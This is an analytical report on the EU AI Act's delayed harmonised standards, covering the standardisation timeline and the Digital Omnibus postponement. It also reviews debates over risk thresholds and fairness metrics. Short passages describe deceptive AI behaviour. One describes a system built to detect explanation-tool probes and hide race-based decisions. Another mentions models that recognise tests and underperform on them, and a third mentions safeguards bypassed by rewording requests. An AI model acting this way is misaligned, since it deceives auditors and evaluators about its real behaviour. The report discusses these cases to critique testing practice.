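# Think-tank analyses of the EU AI Act's standards gap, from Hadrien Pouget's 2023 essay to 2026

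## What does the AI Act leave to technical standards, and how late are they?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which are those in products or fields the Act lists as sensitive, such as medical devices, hiring or credit scoring. The Act states these requirements in general terms, for example that a system must be accurate and secure and that people must be able to oversee it. It leaves the details to technical standards, documents in which specialists agree on how to meet a requirement.

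Most of these standards did not exist when politicians negotiated the law, and by late October 2026 only one had completed the whole procedure. Hadrien Pouget, a policy analyst, doubted in January 2023 that anyone could write adequate ones in time. He returned to the subject with Ranj Zuhdi in a March 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and several European institutes and campaign groups have since written about it too. The EU has used the arrangement they criticise for product safety since 1985.

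### From a phrase in the law to a standard

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, resist over-trusting it, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article's only numerical requirement is that at least two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, with some exceptions for police and border work.

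A recruiter might use software that ranks job applicants. She can overrule a ranking with a click, but she has twenty seconds for each applicant and accepts the ranking 98 times in 100. The Act doesn't specify whether this is effective oversight. A standard could address the question in two ways. It could set a measurable criterion, meaning a test with a metric and a threshold that the product must pass. For example, it might require recruiters using the interface to catch nine in ten of the known bad rankings that testers insert into their queue. Or it could set a process requirement, meaning a rule about how the company must work. The company might have to study how overseers could fail, choose safeguards, try them out on users and keep a record. A company can do all of this and still sell a tool that nobody oversees effectively.

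Older fields have plenty of measurable criteria. In the online guide *Standard Setting* (2022, current version July 2025), Pouget, Holtman and Emborg give the example of lead in food, where a laboratory compares a sample with a fixed limit in parts per million. They think the experts on high-risk AI are unlikely to arrive at similar numbers, because the field is too diverse and lacks decades of experience with stable product types. They expect the standards to describe processes that need expert judgement to run properly.

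Article 14 is one of the Act's essential requirements, the general legal demands in Articles 9 to 15 that a high-risk AI system must meet. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the European Commission's request, that details how to meet a legal requirement. Following one is voluntary. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law assumes that anyone who complies with it meets the requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof. An authority that thinks a system breaks the law has to show it.

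The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for very little on human oversight beyond the law itself. It tells the standards organisations to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14. An earlier passage says section 2.5 will set specific requirements for human oversight, but that section contains none. The instructions on accuracy go further, asking for rules that make companies select, declare and validate their own accuracy metrics and, "where justified", for metrics and levels specific to certain kinds of system. In general, the request accepts specifications based on technology, process or methodology, and asks for "objectively verifiable criteria" only where applicable. So the Commission left the choice between measurable criteria and process requirements largely to the people drafting the standards.

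### The six steps

The route from request to legal effect, as Pouget and colleagues describe it, runs as follows.

1. **Request.** The Commission names the legal requirements that it wants the standards to cover and sets a delivery date. The request for the AI Act went to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that are independent of the EU institutions. They can refuse a request, but organisations like them usually accept even when they doubt the date.
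2. **Drafting.** Experts from the national standards bodies write the text in a joint committee, JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and confidentiality rules forbid them to reveal working drafts. A draft moves on only when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus.
3. **Enquiry.** The national bodies vote and comment on a complete draft. Their comments often contradict each other. The drafters may resolve a quarrel by cutting the disputed passage, which can leave a standard that covers less than the Commission asked for.
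4. **Formal vote.** The national bodies accept or reject the revised text. A rejection can send it back for another round.
5. **Publication.** CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, typically for sale.
6. **Citation.** The Commission compares the standard with its request and with the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

Only the sixth step creates the presumption of conformity. A company can buy and apply a standard after the fifth step, and may learn a good deal from it, but authorities do not yet have to presume conformity.

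### What happens without a standard

The essential requirements bind companies from their date of application whether or not a standard exists. Without one, the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to interpret the law itself. The maker of the recruitment software would decide what "effectively" means, write down its reasons and declare that its product complies. The provider carries out this assessment alone in every sensitive field on the Act's list except biometrics, where it may need an outside assessor.

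Certain products must satisfy a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess them before sale. Once a product is on sale, a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products and can have them withdrawn, may disagree with the provider's reading of the law. Each body judges case by case, and an authority in Lisbon may read Article 14 differently from one in Helsinki.

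While the standards are missing, some manufacturers would also have to pay for an outside assessment that they could otherwise avoid. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it has followed harmonised standards throughout. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or an official substitute, covering all the essential requirements.

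Under Article 41, the Commission may adopt common specifications, its own technical rules, as a substitute for standards. Two conditions apply. First, the standards organisations must have refused the Commission's request, missed the deadline, delivered something that did not match the request, or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, and none may be expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but they are more binding because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

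The first condition is met because the organisations missed their deadline. Whether the second is met is arguable while work on the drafts continues. In July 2025 Pouget and colleagues found no public sign that the Commission meant to use its power to adopt common specifications, and a year later EU lawmakers still listed those specifications as late.

### The record from 2021 to 2026

JTC 21 first met in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act and almost two years before it had a formal request for standards. The Commission adopted that request on 22 May 2023, while negotiators were still changing the law, and asked for them by 30 April 2025.

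The forecasts then slipped. In August 2024 the committee's chair expected to finish by the end of 2025. By April 2025, CEN and CENELEC thought they would probably finish in 2026, according to Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. The deadline passed at the end of that month without automatic consequences. In May, Pouget and colleagues note, media reports on an internal timeline put most of the standards after 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk rules were then due to apply. According to the same reports, this batch would cover only part of the legal requirements.

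On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request to match the final text of the Act and set a new deadline. Article 1 of the European Commission's decision sets that deadline at 31 August 2025. The date is odd because it fell only ten weeks after the decision and well before anyone on the committee expected to finish. The organisations missed this deadline too. Slides from the committee's side, which the Council of the EU, the body of national governments, circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), wrongly give the deadline as August 2026, perhaps because the high-risk rules were due to start then.

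In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of them. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. And a draft that won a positive result at enquiry could skip the formal vote. In that case, the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, so the first version could be published with faults that national bodies had already pointed out. Complaints about who writes the standards, and how openly, have continued. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency, as the European Ombudsman's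 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

The first standard to be completed was EN 18286, on quality management. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), a catalogue entry for the draft. A later entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard seems not to have used the shortcut. Some sources date its publication to July 2026, when CEN and CENELEC published the text, and others to October, when the Commission referenced it. That reference came on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The presumption of conformity dates from October, almost eighteen months after the original deadline.

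EN 18286 is about the company that provides an AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard mainly to Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system and is separate from the essential requirements for the AI system itself. The enquiry draft, whose opening pages CEN reproduces, has chapters on management responsibility, planning, staff competence, design, testing, suppliers and the reporting of serious incidents. It describes quality as compliance with all the duties that the Act places on providers. A recruitment software company that follows the standard will have assigned responsibilities and documented its testing. The standard does not specify how often a recruiter has to catch a bad ranking, because a separate draft covers human oversight.

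That draft was still unfinished in July 2026, when *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, listed the committee's main projects. The table below matches the ten areas of the Commission's request with the titles on that sheet. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Area in the request | Article of the AI Act | Standard or draft |
|---|---|---|
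| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18281, for computer vision only |
| Robustness | 15(4) | None of the JTC 21 titles on the sheet names it |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
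| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

The sheet lists every draft as under development, which could mean anything from a working text to a draft awaiting its final vote. Of the drafts whose stage is on record, the one on risk management had the furthest to go. In October 2025 it was still a working draft and had not reached the enquiry stage. A year later, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, counted one harmonised standard and described the rest as still in development. The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. It points providers of these models to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

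### The Digital Omnibus

By then the EU had moved the deadline for companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's preamble twice cites late standards as a reason, and also cites member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that are to enforce the Act.

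The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have tied the start of the rules to a Commission decision that companies had enough support, including standards. The rules would have applied six months after that decision for the sensitive fields and twelve months after it for regulated products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, even if standards were still missing. Parliament and Council dropped this condition and made the two final dates the start dates. This gave companies a fixed date to plan for, but removed the chance of an earlier start if the standards arrived quickly.

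Sources also differ on when the Omnibus was adopted. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, as its resolution shows (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)), and a footnote in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) dates the Council's decision to 29 June. European Parliament Research gives the adoption date as 29 May, probably a slip for 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

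The Omnibus is less exact about the standards themselves. The European Union wants the Commission to have support measures in place "in due time" but sets no date. A new passage in Article 40 adds to the work by requiring the Commission to request further documents, including harmonised standards where appropriate, that help companies comply with the AI Act and the older product laws together. The delay also gives companies longer to qualify for an existing exemption. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk AI system before the rules apply may keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly.

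Pouget and colleagues thought companies should ideally have the standards about a year before the rules start. For the rules that start in December 2027, that year has already begun. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, so unless the Commission extends it, the committee has less than three months to finish the other nine areas the request covers.

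## Why did Pouget doubt in 2023 that adequate standards could be written?

In January 2023 Hadrien Pouget was a visiting research analyst at the Carnegie Endowment and had published several technical papers on verifying AI systems. On 12 January *Lawfare*, an online publication on law and national security, ran his essay on standards for the draft AI Act, *The EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*. Pouget (2023) worried about the timetable, but he also thought that for the most advanced AI systems, standards good enough to protect people might be impossible to write.

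### The argument

EU product laws are vague on purpose. The drafts of the AI Act called for "suitable" risk management measures and "appropriate" metrics, with little hint of what either word meant. The experts drafting the standards would therefore decide how much innovation to give up for the sake of protection. Pouget wrote that the EU had been willing to put protection first in the past but had little room to do so with AI. The United States and China seemed readier to let developers go ahead before workable standards existed, and the EU feared losing influence if it was more cautious.

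A harmonised standard is also meant to give companies an "objectively verifiable" way of complying, so the drafters could not simply repeat that systems should be accurate and robust. Most recent progress in AI comes from neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. Pouget objected that engineers did not know how to build one that reliably respects people's safety and rights, or how to test whether a finished one does. He mentions a Tesla on autopilot that misses a stop sign and automated hiring that introduces bias. He insists that such failures happen because nobody knows of adequate precautions, not because engineers skip them. He saw little hope that a standards committee would find precautions that the world's leading engineers could not.

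Lawmakers' fallback was to require transparency and human oversight, so that if nobody can guarantee that a system behaves well, people can at least see why it decides as it does and step in. Pouget called this wishful thinking for now, but his evidence on this point covers only explanation, not oversight. A stop button works even on a system that nobody understands, though the recruiter with twenty seconds per applicant would struggle to know when to press it.

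### The evidence

A neural network meant to recognise objects in photographs can learn to recognise the background instead. If most of its training pictures of cows show grass, it may respond to the grass. It will then do well on test pictures from the same collection but fail on a cow standing on a beach. Networks also pick up pixel patterns that happen to fit the training data but are too faint for people to see. Researchers discovered these patterns only when someone thought to look for them. A standards committee has the same problem, because it can write tests only for failures that somebody has already imagined.

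Pouget's second example, then a few weeks old, was ChatGPT. OpenAI had tried to keep the chatbot from producing dangerous content, but users got around the safeguards within hours of its release. ChatGPT is about the hardest case for a tester, since anyone could ask it about anything and many people were trying to break it. Hospital software that reads X-rays is easier to test because its task is narrower and fewer people try to break it.

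On transparency, he cited an experiment with LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for explaining individual decisions. Both work without looking inside the system. To explain why a system rejected a loan application, the tool feeds it many altered copies of the application and records the outputs. It then fits a simple model that gives each feature, such as income or age, a weight, and these weights are the explanation. In symbols, the tool looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the system, L measures how far g's outputs differ from f's on the altered copies, π makes the copies closest to the original count most, and Ω penalises complexity.

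The altered copies often look unlike any real application. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a second program to tell the copies from real inputs. Their system decided purely on race or gender when this program classed an input as real, and used a harmless feature when it classed the input as a copy. They tried this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They report that neither tool flagged race or gender as important for any test case.

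The trick works only if the developer sets out to deceive and the inspector sees only inputs and outputs, so it does not show that the tools mislead an honest developer. Deception still matters for the AI Act, because providers of hiring software assess their own products. A standard that accepted a LIME report showing no bias as proof of fairness would be easy to cheat. The study is strong evidence against tests that rely on such explanations, but much weaker evidence against other tests. An inspector could instead compare how often the system favours each group in real decisions. The bias in these experiments was total, so that comparison would have exposed it at once.

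### How much confidence is enough?

Pouget conceded that for narrow, low-risk uses, the imperfect tools available might be enough if standards were specific to the application. He also conceded that rules on monitoring, documentation and record-keeping would be "an invaluable part of weeding out problematic systems". He accepted that a committee could write process requirements like these, but doubted that anyone could write standards for developing and testing neural networks in high-risk uses that would justify sufficient confidence in the networks. He feared that process requirements alone might create a false sense of security.

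Pouget's argument depends on how much confidence would be sufficient, but he never says. Even an incomplete test can establish something. Suppose testers draw 3,000 past job applications at random, run them through the recruitment software and find no wrongful rejections. They can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, because at any higher rate the sample would have had at least a 95% chance of containing one. This holds only if future applicants resemble past ones and the testers can recognise a wrongful rejection. If a network has learned to rely on the background, the first condition fails as soon as the background changes.

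The tests Pouget criticised can support a limited claim under stated conditions. Whether that is adequate depends on what the AI Act requires, and it does not require certainty. Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after safeguards be "judged to be acceptable", and Article 8 requires providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. Other safety fields also accept some remaining risk. This weakens the argument that no adequate standard is possible because the tests have gaps. But a provider that cannot estimate a risk at all still has no honest basis for calling it acceptable.

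Pouget's other writing from these months is milder. In December 2022, he wrote the first version of the public guide *Standard Setting* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In the current version, Pouget and colleagues list things that a standard on Article 9 could settle without a complete test: to whom a risk must be acceptable, which experts should judge it, when to consult the people affected, and which hazards a competent practitioner should already know about.

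In April 2023 Pouget returned to the subject in a blog post for the Ada Lovelace Institute, *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* He limits his doubt about feasibility there to "legitimate concerns" about "some AI systems", and describes standards as one piece of a puzzle. He argues that medical standards work because they do not have to cover everything, since courts can call expert witnesses and agencies approve new drugs. For dataset bias, his options range from a standard that sets a metric and a threshold to one that merely lists possible metrics, and he wonders whether even a list is too much.

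A footnote in the post mentions an existing measurable criterion for hiring, the American four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb for detecting discrimination, a tool that shortlists half of the men who apply should shortlist at least 40% of the women. The systems that Slack and colleagues built would have failed this test, but the rule would miss many other faults, such as ranking men and women equally badly.

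### Testing in 2026

Pouget allowed for "leaps in knowledge within the next few years". AI systems have become far more capable since then, but testers still cannot say with confidence how they will behave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed evidence published before December 2025, found that computer scientists cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Methods for explaining a model's inner workings rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Pouget made a similar point three years earlier.

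They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use. In one study they cite, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The retrained models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Safeguards against misuse have improved, but researchers have bypassed some of them by rewording harmful requests in the past tense.

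Models have become better at telling a test from real use, a problem not covered in Pouget's essay. In experiments, some have underperformed when tested. Slack and colleagues had to build their switch by hand, but a model that can detect a test by itself may behave differently without its developer intending it. Even a large random sample of cases may then reveal little about how the model behaves afterwards.

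The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) likewise calls evaluation methods "underdeveloped". It adds that developers largely design the safety tests for their own most advanced models and choose much of the data that government experts see.

Both reports deal mainly with general-purpose AI, which limits what they can show about the AI Act's high-risk systems. Scientists on the United Nations panel note that AI built for a single task brings measurable benefits where the task is well defined and the data exist. A tumour detector's results, for example, can be checked against biopsies. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of general-purpose models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so the two categories overlap. Pouget's technical premise has held up well for products built on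 those models, though it was always less certain for narrower products, and these reports do not settle whether it holds for them.

### The three outcomes and what happened

Pouget expected the standards work to end in one of three ways. In the first, the committee would settle for the imperfect tests available, some of which companies can game, and dangerous systems would reach the market. He thought this might be the most likely result if the EU left the work entirely to standards organisations with large industry interests.

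Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI ethics and regulation, shared that suspicion. Her response the same month, *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)* (Bryson, 2023), called Pouget's essay "terrific" and added her own concern that standards too often serve "regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. She did not dispute Pouget's account of neural networks. She was more hopeful about the result, writing that "probably something good will come out", but the only reason she gave was her high opinion of Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the European work. A good chair may well improve how a committee runs, but the committee would still lack tests that nobody has invented.

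The second outcome was that the standards would be unhelpful or unfinished. Pouget pointed to a draft framework from NIST, the American standards agency, which was no more specific than requiring that responses to the most significant risks "are developed, planned, and documented". He thought equally vague European standards would not be approved, because consultants from Ernst & Young would check them for the Commission. If the consultants kept rejecting drafts, or the law took effect first, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities would have to decide case by case, slowly and inconsistently. The Commission has since decided to assess the AI Act standards itself, Pouget and colleagues report, and its 2025 request requires objectively verifiable criteria only where applicable. A standard consisting of process requirements therefore has a better chance of approval than he assumed.

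In the third outcome, which he clearly preferred to weak standards, the EU would accept that some complex systems cannot meet the essential requirements. It would set the bar high enough to keep many neural networks out of high-risk uses until their developers could convince the authorities. Companies would use simpler, less powerful systems in the meantime. This proposal fits poorly with the rest of the essay, because somebody has to decide whether a developer has met the bar, and by Pouget's own account there was no good test for it.

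Events so far come closest to the second outcome, since most of the standards remain unfinished. But the case-by-case rulings Pouget expected have not followed, because legislators postponed the high-risk rules, an option he had not listed. For now, the authorities do not have to judge products without standards, and the eventual standards could still be weak or strict.

The delay is also poor evidence for his technical argument. European standards organisations have often delivered late in older fields, and Pouget and colleagues cite medical devices and radio equipment as examples. Unpaid experts who must agree on standards for a law that is still changing would probably have been slow even if perfect tests had existed. The content of the drafts is better evidence of whether he was right.

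## What did the 2024 Carnegie paper find missing, and have the drafts supplied it?

In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) compared AI standards with those for medical devices, machinery and ordinary software. They found gaps in assessing risk, in reducing it and in dealing with general-purpose models. JTC 21 has since drafted standards under which companies mostly choose and justify their own limits. The public descriptions of these drafts contain no fixed limit that every product must meet.

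### Risk assessment

Manufacturers in regulated sectors list the ways a product could cause harm and give each one a severity and a likelihood. In the example that Pouget and Zuhdi use, "significant" harm means serious injury, permanent impairment or death, "moderate" harm means a minor injury that needs treatment, and "negligible" harm means no injury or temporary discomfort. Likelihood runs from "unlikely" (rare or remote) through "possible" (a few times in the system's lifetime) to "very likely" (frequently or always). The manufacturer plots each risk on a grid and applies a policy on which combinations it will accept. A company might choose this one:

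| | Negligible | Moderate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very likely** | Reduce | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| **Possible** | Acceptable | Reduce | Unacceptable |
| **Unlikely** | Acceptable | Acceptable | Reduce |

Suppose recruitment software marks applicants down for gaps in their work history. As a result, one applicant in 1,000, usually a woman who has taken maternity leave, wrongly misses out on an interview. The fault injures nobody, so its severity is "negligible". If the company measures likelihood per applicant, the fault is also "unlikely", which makes it acceptable under the grid.

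Another company might write its own severity scale, rate losing a chance at a job as "moderate", and count likelihood over the life of the system. At 50,000 applications a year, somebody misses an interview because of the fault about once a week. The company would rate that as "very likely", which makes the same fault unacceptable.

The standards available in 2024 offered no way to decide which company was right. ISO 31000 (general risk management), ISO/IEC 23894 (AI risk) and the American NIST framework all require companies to document the consequences of risks and decide what they will accept. Pouget and Zuhdi found no meaningful guidance in them on how to do so for fundamental rights. Makers of medical devices must also make such judgements, but they can draw on clinical studies and long practice. Questions about discrimination or privacy usually go to courts, and the answers vary between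 EU countries.

CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to fill this gap with numbers because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority to interpret the law. Pouget and Zuhdi therefore recommended that the Commission do it, through guidelines or common specifications. It could define how severe different infringements of a right are and work with civil society on thresholds for acceptable risk.

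### Can anyone set a threshold for discrimination?

The paper's example is software that performs job evaluations. The Commission could decide that a consistent 20 percent disparity in scores between groups, such as men and women, requires further investigation. If men averaged 70 points out of 100, an average of 56 or less for women would meet that threshold. The threshold might be much lower for software that determines access to medical services.

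A limit on the gap between average scores can miss large differences in selection rates. Suppose men average 70 and women 63, a gap of 10 percent, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the company interviews everyone who scores above 80, about 16 percent of the men get an interview but only 4.5 percent of the women. The company is well within the 20 percent limit, but it fails the American four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates and would require about 13 percent of the women to get interviews.

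So whoever sets the threshold must also choose the metric. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, think standards should do neither. They point out that fairness has many mathematical definitions, some of which cannot hold at the same time. Suppose half of the men who apply for a job are suitable but only a fifth of the women are. A tool that shortlists exactly the suitable people makes no mistakes about either sex, but shortlists women at only two-fifths of the men's rate. To equalise the rates, it would have to reject suitable men or pass unsuitable women. Whether equal accuracy or equal shortlisting rates are fairer depends on the job, the law and the reasons why a smaller share of women count as suitable.

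Gornet and Maxwell conclude that rights violations depend too much on context for anyone to use a technical standard to certify that there are none, so a court has to decide. They say a standard can define fairness metrics and explain how to measure them, but should not choose a metric for a given use or set how much unfairness is tolerable. They compare a fairness threshold to a permitted level of discrimination.

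That is a strong objection to a threshold that proves compliance. It is weaker against Pouget and Zuhdi's proposal, whose threshold only starts an investigation, so a gap of 19 percent would not make the software lawful. In guidelines, the number could remain a warning sign. But common specifications carry a presumption of conformity, so a company with a 19 percent gap might cite the number to claim that it complies. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest either guidelines or common specifications without discussing this difference.

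### Risk mitigation

Established standards are more specific about what to do once a risk is too high. IEC 61508, the international standard on the safety of electronic systems and their software, assigns one of four "safety integrity levels" according to the risk that a failure would pose. A table sets out what developers must do at each level, and the level also determines how well the system must perform. The car and medical-device industries use adapted versions of the standard.

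For some diagnostic tests, the EU even sets the pass mark. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) contains common specifications for tests for HIV, SARS-CoV-2 and several other infections. The Commission wrote them because harmonised standards did not exist for certain legal requirements. A first-line laboratory test for HIV antibodies must detect every one of at least 500 positive samples. It must also give correct results for at least 99.5% of a sample of 5,000 or more uninfected blood donors, which allows up to 25 false positives in 5,000.

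The requirements for a rapid antigen test for SARS-CoV-2 are easier to meet. It must detect more than 80% of at least 100 first-week infections found by a laboratory's genetic test, so it may miss almost one in five. It must also give a negative result for more than 98% of at least 300 uninfected people. By setting these figures, the Commission decided how much risk is acceptable, which nobody has done for hiring software.

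Pouget and Zuhdi write that this regulation, their model of a mature specification, leaves very little ambiguity. That is true of the tests just described, but many of the entries for tests that detect HIV's genetic material are vague, requiring only performance "according to the state of the art".

Gornet and Maxwell make the broader claim that performance thresholds for AI are nearly impossible, because AI is probabilistic and its results depend on the data and the situation. Diagnostic tests are probabilistic too, and their accuracy depends on who takes them. The Commission's regulation deals with this by prescribing the samples, which must include different stages of disease, variants of the virus and, for most tests, pregnant women. The Commission could probably do something similar for software that looks for tumours. It would be much harder for hiring software, because nobody finds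 out how a rejected applicant would have done the job, whereas further tests can establish whether a patient had HIV.

AI had few standards of this kind in 2024. IEEE 7001, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an American professional body, came fairly close. It defines five tiers of transparency towards users, auditors and the public. Among other things, it requires a function that gives users "a brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity". An inspector can check that the function exists, but researchers still disagree about what makes an explanation effective. Pouget and Zuhdi also object that the tiers are not linked to a risk assessment, so a recruitment software company cannot tell which tier it needs.

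The 2024 Carnegie paper supports its case with a study from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) compared eight IEEE documents with the draft AI Act: five standards or draft standards and three sets of certification criteria. Two experts reviewed each document and scored how fully it covered the relevant articles, up to a maximum of 1. The draft of IEEE 7001 scored 0.75 on record-keeping but only 0.38 on human oversight. The reviewers wanted more precise definitions of words such as "detailed" and "appropriate".

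Pouget and Zuhdi report that all eight documents had middling or poor ratings for maturity and detail, but the study itself is more favorable. Soler Garrido and colleagues call IEEE 7000, on ethics in system design, a "mature specification", and they note that many of the documents predate the proposal for the AI Act. Low scores are less damning for standards that IEEE wrote for another purpose. Their main reservation about IEEE 7000, which applies to process requirements in general, is that a company can follow the whole process and still choose ethical criteria that do not match the risks in the Act.

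Pouget and Zuhdi doubted that more precise standards would come easily, because the usual way of checking software does not work for systems that learn from data. Engineers normally check each part of a program against its specification, then check the parts together. In a payroll program, for example, a tester can check the part that calculates overtime against the employment contract. A neural network that ranks applicants has no separate part for judging experience, because training spreads that ability across a very large number of numerical settings. Testers therefore have to examine the behaviour of the whole network. For this reason, IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems.

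Regulators have managed without AI standards in at least one field, medical devices. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices carried the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU law, and over half of them were for radiology. Most did one narrow task learned from well-defined data, so regulators understood them well enough to judge. This supports the paper's recommendation that the EU invest in AI expertise at market surveillance authorities and notified bodies. Pouget and Zuhdi also wanted each standard to state which technologies and uses it covers, and sector standards to adapt the general ones to their field. For example, an explanation of an AI system's output helps someone reviewing a hiring decision, but an emergency doctor may have no time to read one.

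### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, advised that requirements should apply across sectors as far as possible, with additions for particular sectors or types of system where necessary. The researchers accepted that standards might not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Instead, each provider would choose its own, which would have to be "demonstrably appropriate and effective".

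This is a process requirement that produces a measurable criterion. The recruitment software company would have to decide, say, that recruiters must catch nine in ten bad rankings, defend that figure, and then pass its own test. How much protection this gives depends on how hard a low figure is to defend.

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, takes this approach. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the summary in *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, Germany's standards body. JTC 21 finalised the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. The enquiry version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dates from May 2026.

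The draft improves on a scale based on physical injuries because it covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. A company could no longer call a lost interview negligible just because nobody got hurt, but it would still decide how many lost interviews are acceptable. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer set acceptable risk levels. But some devices, such as HIV tests, must meet detailed numerical rules as well. For AI, such numbers would have to come from the more specialised drafts.

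The draft on bias, prEN 18283, does not seem to set thresholds. The summary in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* mentions none, and DIN's catalogue lists an English version of CEN's draft for November 2026. The bias covered in the summary includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which suggests that companies will have a large say in what counts as bias. The draft includes fairness metrics and bias tests, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an April 2026 survey of the rules. An older technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, has separate sections on four fairness metrics. These include demographic parity, which compares selection rates across groups, and equality of opportunity, which compares how often suitable people in each group succeed. Gornet and Maxwell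 think a catalogue of this sort is what a standard can properly offer.

Large parts of the data draft, prEN 18284, were still unfinished in April, especially those on sensitive personal data. Those parts also matter for bias, because a company cannot measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. *AI Agents Under EU Law* does not mention thresholds for data quality.

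According to CEN, the draft on the accuracy of computer vision systems, prEN 18281, contains quantitative metrics and guidance on selecting and interpreting them. It would not help a company whose software ranks written applications. In April, *AI Agents Under EU Law* also listed prEN 18229-2 as a general draft on accuracy and robustness, with performance metrics and testing frameworks. By July, Luxembourg's list of the committee's projects used that number for a project on transparency, and the only accuracy draft on the list was the one on computer vision. It is unclear what happened to the general material.

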